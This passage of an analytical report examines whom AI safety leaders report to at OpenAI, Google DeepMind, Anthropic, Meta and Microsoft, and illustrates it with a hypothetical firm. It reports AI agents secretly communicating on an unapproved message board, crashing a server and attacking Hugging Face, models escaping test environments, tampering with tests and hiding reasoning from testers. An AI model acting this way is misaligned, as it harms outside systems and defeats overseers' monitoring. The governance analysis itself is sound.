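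The Hugging Face attack was such a combination. The agents could break into systems, which cyber specialists test for. They also began sharing a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep most of its agents isolated from each other. Communication between agents does not obviously belong to cybersecurity, biology or self-improvement. But the Preparedness team had its own head when the attack took place, so having a central team does not guarantee that someone will notice how the risks combine.

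TNW concludes that no single team now has a complete view. Jain also runs the rest of safety systems, and she had held an interim post for only a few weeks when the team lost its head, which would weaken any reply from OpenAI that she has that view. Axios also cites a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" around her, among those who oversee the alignment of OpenAI's most powerful models. Chen, two levels above Jain, has a complete view only if she and Glaese pass everything on.

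OpenAI's spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" in August, without the word "interim", which may have been shorthand. OpenAI does not seem to have announced a permanent head of safety systems by late November 2026.

Oddly, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction on incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, it planned to centralize its response to them. The company apparently sees the value of one overview after something has gone wrong, and the same reasoning seems to apply beforehand.

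### Alignment research at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The other two leading developers have also placed alignment work inside research, though the clearest evidence is from 2024 and either company may have reorganized since.

Google DeepMind is a research laboratory inside a much larger company. In August 2024, its safety researchers published an account of their organization on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. Anca Dragan led safety and alignment, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory, was "executive sponsor". One group in her organization did safety training for the then-current Gemini models, the kind of integration Chen describes. An executive sponsor is not necessarily a boss, so the account does not show who set Dragan's goals and pay.

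Whether Dragan reports to the laboratory's chief executive matters less than it would elsewhere, because within Google the chief executive is himself something like a head of research. He could settle a dispute between Dragan and the people who train Gemini, but a dispute with another Google division over a product that used the model would have to go above him.

The evidence on Anthropic's reporting line is secondhand. When Jan Leike moved there from OpenAI in May 2024 to lead a new alignment team, TechCrunch said, citing an unnamed source, that he would report to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. Kaplan co-founded Anthropic and was first author on a well-known paper about how language models improve as they get larger. Any concern about Chen judging safety findings also applies to Kaplan.

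The level above differs. A dispute between Kaplan and a product executive would go to Daniela Amodei, while one between Chen and Brockman goes to Altman.

If these descriptions still hold, the reporting line cannot explain much of the difference in the companies' records. Frenkel and colleagues note that OpenAI's models were involved in the largest known number of worrying incidents, but that Google and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their models escaped testing environments and attacked other systems. Meta has disclosed such cases too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have roughly the same arrangement, so something else, perhaps security or the pressure of deadlines, must account for OpenAI's higher number.

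### Which questions get attention

Ben will gladly fund safety research that also helps him train a better model. He wants to know why the model tampers with tests, why it ignores instructions on long tasks and whether his staff can tell from its reasoning when it is about to go wrong. Farah's team would get computing power for these studies and a quick answer when it asked to change the training. Studies of deception may also do well, since they need the same access and many researchers find them interesting.

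The head of research has less reason to commission work that might restrict his own department. Farah can ask him whether someone should monitor his researchers' experiments as closely as Chloe monitors her customers, or whether Larkfield should train its next model more slowly or give up a method that makes models harder to understand. But he would be paying for a study that would most likely be used to argue against his plans.

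Questions that have little to do with training can get neglected, such as what customers do with a model a year after its release and how it affects people who never chose to use it. According to Tom's Guide, Bakalar, the head of ethics who left OpenAI in August, was its only dedicated ethicist. Her departure may have had nothing to do with the merger. But a head of research notices within days when nobody is testing a new model, and could take much longer to notice that nobody is doing Bakalar's job.

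## Safety leaders who report to product, policy or legal executives

Some companies put safety staff under a product executive, and others put them under a policy or legal executive. A product executive would probably notice sooner that nobody was doing Bakalar's job, because customers complain to her. None of these executives trains models, so their safety staff see a new model later than Chen's do. But safety staff can benefit from a product executive's power to change what customers use, a policy executive's knowledge of what governments are about to demand, or a legal executive's ability to tell colleagues that a plan is illegal.

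### Product executives

Some failures are too rare to find reliably before launch. Suppose Larkfield's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000. If Farah's team tests it with 5,000 conversations, they have about a 39% chance of seeing the failure at least once. After launch, at 10 million conversations a day, the failure happens about 1,000 times a day, and Chloe's staff can find it in complaints and logs. If Farah reports to Chloe, Farah sees those logs too, and the engineers who can add a warning or remove the feature work for the same boss.

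Ana judges Chloe by launches and growth. A warning that makes the chatbot safer might drive away 2% of its users, and Chloe would have to explain the loss. She has much more reason to fix a fault that annoys customers than to look into a feature that they love but that harms some of them, such as flattery that keeps lonely people talking to the chatbot all night.

In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, whose main job was to prevent harm from the company's AI. Verdict reported that most of the staff moved to the generative AI team, which Meta had formed that February to develop products, and the rest moved to AI infrastructure. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* quotes Meta representative Jon Carvill as saying the staff would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts" on responsible AI.

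The move put safety staff beside people who could change products. It also ended a team whose members could compare findings. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* notes that Meta had laid off some of them earlier that year. If safety work at Meta got worse after 2023, it would be hard to say how much the new managers contributed to the decline.

Meta had already disbanded a similar group, Responsible Innovation, in 2022. The group had around two dozen engineers, ethics experts and other staff. Meta said it remained committed to the group's objectives (Fortune, 2022), but this is weak evidence about whether it was, because a company would say so in either case.

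By 2026 Meta's safety staff worked in several parts of Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI organization. In *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Huang (2025) names Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman as the organization's leaders and says Wang reports to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to a Verge article copied on TechYes, Wang's August 2025 memo put the "Trust" teams in the Products & Applied Research division, with the assistant and voice teams.

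In June 2026 Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI, a startup that tests and protects AI systems. Two were to report to Friedman and the third to the head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, according to *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (Axios, 2026). By October Meta was letting the Virtue AI hires go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said the organization remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

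Meta had safety and security staff under both product and research, and it is unclear whether the company has a single safety leader. The best-known candidate may be Summer Yue, a specialist in safety and alignment. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue*, a thin source, lists her as a director at Meta but gives no reporting line.

Whom a safety leader reports to may matter less at Meta than elsewhere. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive* relays a New York Times report that Wang wanted to catch up with rivals' models, while two senior colleagues wanted products that people would use. Wang also reportedly complained of Zuckerberg's "tight grip" on AI. If that is right, Zuckerberg makes many of the decisions himself, and he has a lot at stake in moving quickly. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, puts his bet on Wang's organization at more than $100 billion.

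### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy. Her team wrote rules and safeguards for how people could use the company's products. In October 2025 Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Beiermeister opposed the plan and raised concerns about OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal in February.

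OpenAI's stated reason was that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. Futurism quotes the company's statement that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the company". She told the Journal that the discrimination allegation was "absolutely false".

It is unclear why OpenAI dismissed her. The timing fits either retaliation or a complaint that happened to arrive that winter. It would help to know whether her colleague complained before or after she objected to adult mode, and who looked into the complaint.

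Beiermeister's reporting line is also unclear, because the press accounts do not name her superior. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, spoke to reporters about adult mode, according to The American Bazaar. If Beiermeister reported to Simo, she was objecting to her own boss's launch, which is the conflict that critics of placing safety leaders under product executives worry about. But a vice president of product policy could just as easily report to a policy or legal executive.

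Giving Beiermeister a different boss might not have changed much. Altman had publicly promised the feature, so any boss would have had to persuade him to break that promise.

### Policy executives

Suppose Larkfield hires Helen to manage its relations with governments, and Farah reports to her. Helen has no launch of her own to defend. She learns months ahead which tests officials want, and if Farah finds a danger that other companies' models probably share, Helen knows whom to call. She also has a reason to want accurate findings, because she needs officials to believe what Larkfield tells them.

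However, Helen needs the same officials to like Larkfield. If Farah finds that the model helps hackers shortly before parliament votes on an AI bill, Helen has a reason to withhold the finding until after the vote.

Facebook (now Meta) had this conflict for years. The teams that wrote and enforced its content rules reported to Joel Kaplan, its vice president of global public policy, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook staff complained for years about their lobbyists’ power*, a summary of a POLITICO report on leaked documents. Kaplan also ran Facebook's lobbying and had worked in George W. Bush's White House. Business Insider's *A 'lobbyist who has to make the president happy'* (2021) quotes a former employee who objected to having the head of content policy report to "a lobbyist who has to make the president happy".

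In a December 2020 memo seen by BuzzFeed News, a data scientist claimed that Kaplan's team "regularly protects powerful constituencies". The examples included lifting penalties for misinformation from right-wing pages and briefly blocking a plan to stop recommending political groups before the 2020 election. Four employees who resigned after that election named the policy organization as an obstacle to their work and asked for a reorganization. The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules* describes another memo, from September 2020, that called for a "firewall" around the content teams.

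Facebook rejected the criticism. A spokesman, Corey Chambliss, told POLITICO that public policy was "just one of many groups consulted" and that no team's opinion counted for more than another's. His colleague Joe Osborne called the complaints "warmed over conspiracy theories" about one man.

Chambliss's reply covers who gives an opinion on a decision, but not the employees' objection, which was about who set the content teams' goals and judged their work. It also conflicts with a leaked presentation that Business Insider quotes, in which a data scientist wrote that policy staff "commonly veto launches" that would hurt politically sensitive people. The presentation is one employee's view, though, and most of the people quoted thought Facebook was too soft on the right. In 2020 Stone, already a company spokesman, said that people on both sides of the aisle criticized Facebook (Anchorage Daily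 News, 2020).

The critics' evidence also suggests that the reporting line was only part of the problem. Policy staff helped review major changes to the news feed, even though the engineers who made those changes presumably did not report to Kaplan.

The journalist Benjamin Wofford gives another example in *One Man's Outsized Influence on Facebook- and the World*, an interview by Hendrix (2022). In December 2015 Donald Trump, then a candidate, posted a video proposing to ban Muslims from entering the United States. Wofford says the video plainly broke Facebook's rules. Kaplan spoke first at an emergency meeting of executives and warned of a Republican backlash. By the end of the meeting, the executives had invented an exemption for newsworthy statements by public figures.

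Kaplan got his way by persuading people, which he could have done no matter who managed the content teams. A firewall would have helped more with the small decisions that never reach such a meeting and that employees make by guessing what their boss would like.

Placing AI safety under a policy executive may be less risky than placing content moderation there, because a finding about biological weapons has no obvious opponent, while removing a politician's post offends that politician at once. The pressure comes when a finding implies a rule that the government doesn't want. Kaplan was promoted to lead Meta's whole global policy team in January 2025, according to Semafor's *Meta will appoint Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025).

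### Google's moves in 2024

Google kept one group of safety staff in its global affairs division and moved another to the laboratory that builds the models. The Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, was part of the office of compliance and integrity in global affairs until January 2024, according to a Wired report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. The team's founder, Jen Gennai, then left her post, and Google moved 90% of the team to trust and safety. Trust and safety was also part of global affairs, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*.

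Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said the move brought the team to the center of trust and safety work that was "baked into our product reviews and plans". But Wired's sources said nobody had told them how reviews against the AI principles would work afterward, according to *Discover Google AI Ethics Team Crumbles As Leader Departs And Faces Restructuring*, a blog post by the software vendor HyScaler.

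In April Google announced that the Responsible AI teams in its research division would join Google DeepMind, which also does the company's alignment research. Google explained in *Building for our AI future* that the move would bring the teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled". It also promised in the announcement to invest more in AI testing within trust and safety.

This division of work makes sense because people who study models need to be near training, and people who review products need to be near launches. The reviewers may have had Facebook's problem, depending on who else was in global affairs. In 2021 Google's content and public policy teams answered to different executives, according to Business Insider. If global affairs also handles government relations, as seems likely from its name, those executives may share a boss further up. That would still be a milder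 conflict than Kaplan's, because a boss two levels up sees fewer of the decisions. Google may have reorganized since 2024.

### Legal executives

Most employees of a large company expect to ask a lawyer before they launch anything. If Farah reports to David, her review can become part of that routine. Few executives will go ahead with a plan once the chief lawyer has written that it is illegal. Where the law requires a safety assessment, Farah also gets a deadline that Chloe can't move.

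The main objection is that many dangerous things are legal. Suppose Farah suspects that the model hides its reasoning from her testers. If no law forbids this, David may see no urgent problem. He may even see the investigation as a risk, since a written finding could hurt Larkfield in court if the company launched the model anyway. He might ask Farah to tell him about it in person rather than in writing, which would leave Ana with nothing to read. But courts often protect confidential exchanges between a company and its lawyers, so staff may write to David more frankly than they would to Chloe.

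Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is partly legal in character. Its head, Natasha Crampton, was lead counsel to the company's advisory committee on responsible AI before she set up the office. The office contributes to discussions of new laws, according to UN Global Compact's *Natasha Crampton*, so it also does some of Helen's job.

Crampton's superior is hard to identify. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a post from March 2026, describes her office as reporting "into the Microsoft Board of Directors". It also describes a company-wide council on responsible AI under Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Brad Smith, the president. Crampton shared the byline of the post *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025) with Hutson, the head of the Trusted Technology Group. That hints that her office belongs to the group, but a shared byline doesn't show that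 Hutson manages Crampton.

Directors rarely set a vice president's pay or approve her hires, so most likely the office reports to the board on the content of its work and Crampton reports to an executive on administrative matters. Microsoft's September 2026 account of the program, *Responsible AI in 2026*, does not name that executive.

The March post explains more clearly how reviews work in Microsoft's IT department. Engineers must register each AI project in an internal tool. A "champion" from their own part of the company reviews the project's impact assessment. Before release, specialists from Crampton's office, security and privacy review sensitive uses and anything that involves generative AI. Champions presumably report to managers in their own division, so the first reviewer may well have the same boss as the people who want to launch the project.

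The department has more than 80 AI projects under way, including an agent that reports burnt-out lights and another that finds teriyaki in the canteens. A routine process is good at making sure that nobody skips the form, and according to the post, lower legal and compliance risk will spare staff delayed releases. Projects like these don't test whether the same process would stop a seriously dangerous model.

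There is some evidence that such an office looks beyond compliance. In 2026 Microsoft rewrote its internal standard for responsible AI, and it applies some of its strictest measures to the systems most capable of hacking. It has also begun to examine how agents, tools and people affect one another, since a check on a single product can miss dangers that arise from these interactions. This account comes from Microsoft itself and gives no example of a product that the office delayed.

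### Which questions come first

Suppose Farah has staff for three studies this year. Her superior's job will influence which ones she picks:

| Superior | Likely to come early | Likely to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe (product) | Are criminals using the chatbot to write scams? | Does the most popular feature harm heavy users? |
| Helen (policy) | Can the model help with the cyberattack that a minister asked about? | Does Larkfield need stricter regulation than it is lobbying for? |
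| David (legal) | Could the family of an injured user sue? | Does the model behave differently when it detects a test? |

A head of research can easily neglect the early questions, which are about people who are already getting hurt or may be soon. A safety leader under Chloe, Helen or David would find it easier to staff work like Bakalar's.

Research on models that have no customers yet tends to be delayed. No user has complained about these models, and unless a law covers internal experiments, neither Helen nor David has much reason to ask about them. The model behind the Hugging Face attack had no customers yet. At Larkfield, Chloe's staff could offer Ben their product guardrails for his experiments, but if he declined, they would have to ask Ana.

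## Safety committees and reporting to the board

If Ana refused too, only Larkfield's board could overrule her. Directors can take part in safety decisions in several ways, all of which people tend to call "oversight".

Ana could set up a management committee, in which Farah, Ben, Chloe and David meet every Thursday to advise her on launches. The board could set up a board committee of three directors who don't work for Larkfield, with the power to question Ana and her staff about safety and to stop a launch. Or the board could manage Farah itself, setting her goals and pay and deciding whether she keeps her job.

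| Arrangement | Who has the last word on a launch | Who sets Farah's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Management committee | Ana | Farah's usual boss |
| Board committee | The directors on the committee | Farah's usual boss |
| Farah reports to the board | Ana, unless the board steps in | The board |

Only the last arrangement changes Farah's reporting line. The argument for it, and in a weaker form for a board committee, is:

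1. Directors are under less pressure to launch than executives are.
2. Directors receive accurate information about safety.
3. Directors can judge that information and act on it in time.

### Committees of managers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a management committee that advises the company's leaders. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, makes the group responsible for determining which threats matter, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. This summary comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), an update by lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. OpenAI does not seem to have published a current list of the group's members.

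In May 2026 OpenAI also published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with rules in California and the European Union. According to Not For Private Gain, it leaves out the group's responsibilities. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but bypassing the group probably wouldn't carry the same legal risk.

Google DeepMind's safety councils appear to be management committees as well. In 2025 the laboratory described a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, which dealt with extreme risks from more capable systems. Legg works for the laboratory, so his council could not be independent of it in the way outside directors might be. It is unclear who sits on either council in late 2026.

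One advantage of a management committee is that its members know the models and can meet at a few hours' notice. It can also bring together specialists who would otherwise never discuss their work with each other, such as Larkfield's cyber and self-improvement leaders.

Everyone at the meeting has a conflict of interest, because they all work for someone who wants the launch. Farah, for example, can speak against Ben's model at the meeting, but she has to discuss her salary with him the next day.

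### From a committee of insiders to a committee of directors

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee initially included both directors and managers. OpenAI announced the committee on May 28, 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), less than ten days after dissolving its superalignment team (Fortune, 2024). Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. The other members were OpenAI's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security.

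Counting Altman, six of the nine original members of OpenAI's safety committee worked for the company. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) predicted that the committee was unlikely to satisfy OpenAI's critics. The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days, so the people who ran those processes were helping to evaluate them. It could only make recommendations to the full board.

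The 90-day review concluded, among other things, that the committee should become independent. In September 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman had left it. Zico Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and retired general Paul Nakasone, according to *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* (SD Times). The committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

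The safety leaders lost their seats on OpenAI's safety committee along with Altman. The head of safety systems had served on the earlier committee with the directors, though Altman, her chief executive, was also a member. From September, OpenAI's leaders would instead brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. The change was probably worthwhile, because a committee cannot easily judge managers who belong to it, but it left the directors dependent on whichever leaders OpenAI sent to brief them.

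### The committee's powers since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the change on conditions that he set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Several of them concern the Safety and Security Committee:

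- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safety measures, and can halt a release even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and must receive any safety information that the company's board receives.
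- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

The Safety and Security Committee's powers cover models and information, but the memorandum gives it no say in who leads safety at OpenAI, what that person earns or whether they keep the job. The memorandum also puts the compensation committee at the company, not the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board described the Safety and Security Committee's authority more fully in a written decision in September 2024. OpenAI has not released that decision, so the committee may have some influence over appointments that outsiders can't see.

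No safety leader appears to report to the committee. Jain reports to Glaese. When Altman hired Scandinaro as head of preparedness, he said the two would work together on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The committee had no known staff of its own as of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found. Kolter can presumably ask Jain for her views, but she would be discussing the work of people who manage her.

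### Whether directors feel less pressure to launch

Directors don't have their own launches to defend, and at OpenAI they are not supposed to weigh profits against safety. But in early September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The same director could therefore have to consider both how soon the company can sell shares to the public and whether to delay a model that investors are waiting for.

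Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are major OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. These ties may matter less than they seem to, because a customer wants the new model early but also suffers if it leaks customers' data or breaks into someone's network.

The memorandum required that by late October 2026 OpenAI have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9, Paul Christiano joined that board and the Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on that board. He therefore seems to meet the requirement.

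Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He wrote that his decision to join the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

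A director with these views is unlikely to give in to impatient investors and approve a dangerous model. But he is only one member of a committee, and OpenAI's nonprofit board, which chose him, could choose someone less cautious next time.

### Whether directors hear the truth

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within days. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. As a result, she said, the directors could not tell how well those processes were working.

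Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that a law firm had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that worries about product safety had not caused it. His reply did not address whether the old board had received bad information about safety, which could have happened even if it dismissed Altman for other reasons.

Toner has an interest in justifying her vote, and OpenAI has an interest in defending its chief executive. Some of the dispute came up again at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, where jurors watched Toner's video deposition. Former directors and a former employee said they had raised concerns about safety processes, according to Courthouse News. The employee, Rosie Campbell, had worked on AI safety and testified for Musk's side, Piedmont Exedra reported. Their testimony adds witnesses who were unhappy with how OpenAI handled safety, but Toner's account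 is still the main evidence on whether the directors received wrong information, which matters more for understanding reporting to the board.

If she is right, the old board could dismiss the chief executive but had no reliable way to find out when it should. A safety leader who reported to the board, or who at least had the right to meet the directors without Altman, might have told them how the safety processes really worked.

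The Hugging Face attack raises the same problem for the present committee. OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board since May 12, 2026. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to a cyber evaluation but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack followed within a week.

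Not For Private Gain says the public does not know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these earlier incidents. If nobody did, the committee's power to halt a release could not have helped, especially since OpenAI never intended to release the models involved. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better monitoring of the tests, but only if it had known something was wrong with them.

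A reporting line to the board would not have solved all of this. OpenAI's staff did not understand in May what the message board meant, so they could not have reported the danger to the directors. A reporting line might have helped more with the decision on June 27. By then somebody at OpenAI had noticed the activity and judged it tolerable, and a safety leader who answered to the directors would have had a reason to tell them about that judgment, if she had heard of it.

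In November 2026 Bonta, who had negotiated the committee's powers a year earlier, sued OpenAI over the attack. He alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case proceeds far enough, it may reveal what the directors knew.

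### Whether directors can judge what they hear and act in time

Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, and Christiano has spent much of his career on alignment. With both on the committee, OpenAI's directors are better able to question a safety evaluation than most companies' directors would be.

There is also some evidence that the committee acts. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked to delay a model "two times". He said that on many other occasions its requests for more information before a final review had ended up delaying a model. He reported no pushback from the company.

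Kolter's testimony is the best evidence for a board committee at any AI developer, but it would be more useful with dates. Holding back a model for three days while somebody finishes a document is quite different from holding it back for three months because the model is dangerous. Kolter also has more reason than anyone to think that the committee works, though he testified under oath.

The committee's members serve part-time and don't seem to have anyone to read test results for them. This may not be OpenAI's fault, because the memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. If the committee has no staff, its directors may not have asked for any.

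Taylor's testimony at the trial suggests one reason they might not have. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research, so he may not have been thinking of oversight. But a chair who sees safety as the company's job is less likely to hire people at the nonprofit to check on it.

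A reporting line to the board can also be too slow. Suppose Larkfield's board meets every 13 weeks and Ben finishes a new model every six. If Farah's concerns come up at random times, they wait an average of six and a half weeks for the next meeting. By then, Ben has finished the model she was worried about and started another. The reporting line therefore does little good unless Farah can call a director and the board can make decisions between meetings.

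Another limit is that a board may be unable to enforce a decision it has the legal right to make. OpenAI's directors had a clear right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they could not prevent his return. The committee may have more success delaying a single model, which is much less drastic and gives executives less reason to fight. But nobody knows what would happen if the committee tried to hold back a model that OpenAI badly needed before a stock market listing.

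### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, formal duties under its safety framework. It was the first company to publish such a framework and promised from the beginning to appoint this officer, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. The officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or release models on the basis of Anthropic's risk assessments, reviewing major contracts, making sure the work has enough resources, and receiving reports that someone has broken the policy. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

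Anthropic's policy does not name the officer. The company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, in October 2024 and doesn't seem to have announced a successor. The previous holder, Sam McCandlish, was the chief technology officer, so both times Anthropic chose a co-founder who already had a senior technical job.

Kaplan is therefore not strictly a safety leader, and his position is closer to Ben's. As a co-founder he is hard to ignore, but when he decides whether a risk assessment is good enough, he may be deciding whether his own colleagues' research can go ahead.

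In practice, the Responsible Scaling Officer seems to work for Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and to inform the board rather than report to it. Dario Amodei has said that the company's senior leaders report to her, and the policy gives the board no role in choosing the officer, setting his pay or dismissing him.

### What reaches Anthropic's board and trust

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and why the company continues to develop and release them. Staff draft the report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may do with its models as a result.

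The executives then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints directors. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. But the criticism lets them see whether the executives overrode any objections, so they learn more than they would from a chief executive's summary.

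The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. On paper, neither reports to the other, so their common superior is the board.

Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the company's decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a company's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

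Suppose that Larkfield's competitors already sell models that could help criminals build a biological weapon, and that Farah estimates the chance of such an attack at 5% a year, or 5.2% if Larkfield releases its model too. Ana might say that 5.2% is alarming, but that Larkfield adds only 0.2 percentage points and might as well release the model. At Anthropic, a decision based mainly on this argument would need the consent of the board and the trust. If Ana instead argued that her model couldn't help criminals at all, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the release by themselves.

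It makes sense to treat the two arguments differently because every developer can say that its competitors are just as dangerous. If they all act on that claim, the total risk can grow a great deal while each adds only a little. An executive who wants to launch will also find the argument tempting, which is a good reason to require approval from people who don't run the company.

The weak point is that someone has to decide whether marginal risk analysis played a "major role." Anthropic doesn't specify who does this, but interpreting the policy is one of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties, so Kaplan could end up deciding whether a report he wants to approve also needs the board's approval. He couldn't easily do so in secret, because the board and the trust will get the report in any case, and at least 200 employees will see it unredacted.

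Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. This partly addresses the problem Toner described, because the trustees do not have to rely only on what managers tell them.

The board and the trust can approve a report before the reviewers have commented on it. Anthropic must send the report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and the reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before approval and may later require this.

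The board also receives quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, and it has to approve any change to the policy after consulting the trust. But the Amodeis both manage Anthropic and sit on the board, so they are present for some of what the board hears about the company's management.

### A safety leader who works for the board

No major AI developer is known to have a safety leader who reports to the board on the content of their work and whose pay the board decides. Microsoft makes the closest claim, saying that its Office of Responsible AI reports to the board, but this probably covers only the content of the work.

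Suppose Larkfield tries it anyway. The board hires Farah, agrees on her goals with her each year and meets her four times a year without Ana. She could then investigate questions that no executive would give her, such as whether Ana understated a risk when she last spoke to the directors. She would also have less to fear from Ben, who could complain about her but not cut her pay.

Directors' interests would affect Farah's agenda, though. They are likely to ask about disasters that could destroy the company or land them in court. Like Ana, most of them would not think to ask for slow technical work. They would probably let Farah do it if she proposed it, since they would lose nothing personally, but they could not tell whether she was doing it well.

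Her daily work would become harder, because directors are badly placed to settle small disputes or get her early access to a model. Ben's researchers, who supply much of what she has to report to the board, might also start to see her as an inspector.

Larkfield could split Farah's reporting line. She would report administratively to Ana and functionally to the board, and Ana would need the board's agreement to dismiss her. Companies often treat the head of internal audit this way. Ana would still control most of what Farah needs to do her job, and could hinder her by delaying approval of new staff, without changing the testing plan.

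## Independent risk officers and internal auditors

Even if Farah reported to the board, she would be assessing Larkfield's safety work for the directors after doing much of it herself, including picking the tests and helping write the safeguards. Another proposal is to split her job rather than change whom she reports to. The people who make the model safer would still work closely with it, and people who report to someone else would check their work.

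The three lines model is the usual way to organize independent risk officers and internal auditors. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI companies. Schuett thinks the model probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s. It became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey he cites, three quarters of the internal audit professionals who knew the model said their organization followed it.

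### The three lines at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's safety framework allows a release only if the model, with its safeguards on, succeeds at no more than 5 of 100 hacking tasks.

Ben's research team and Chloe's product team are the first line. They own the risk, meaning they have to find and reduce it, because they are the ones who can change the model or the product. Ben's staff run the hacking test, and the model succeeds at three tasks.

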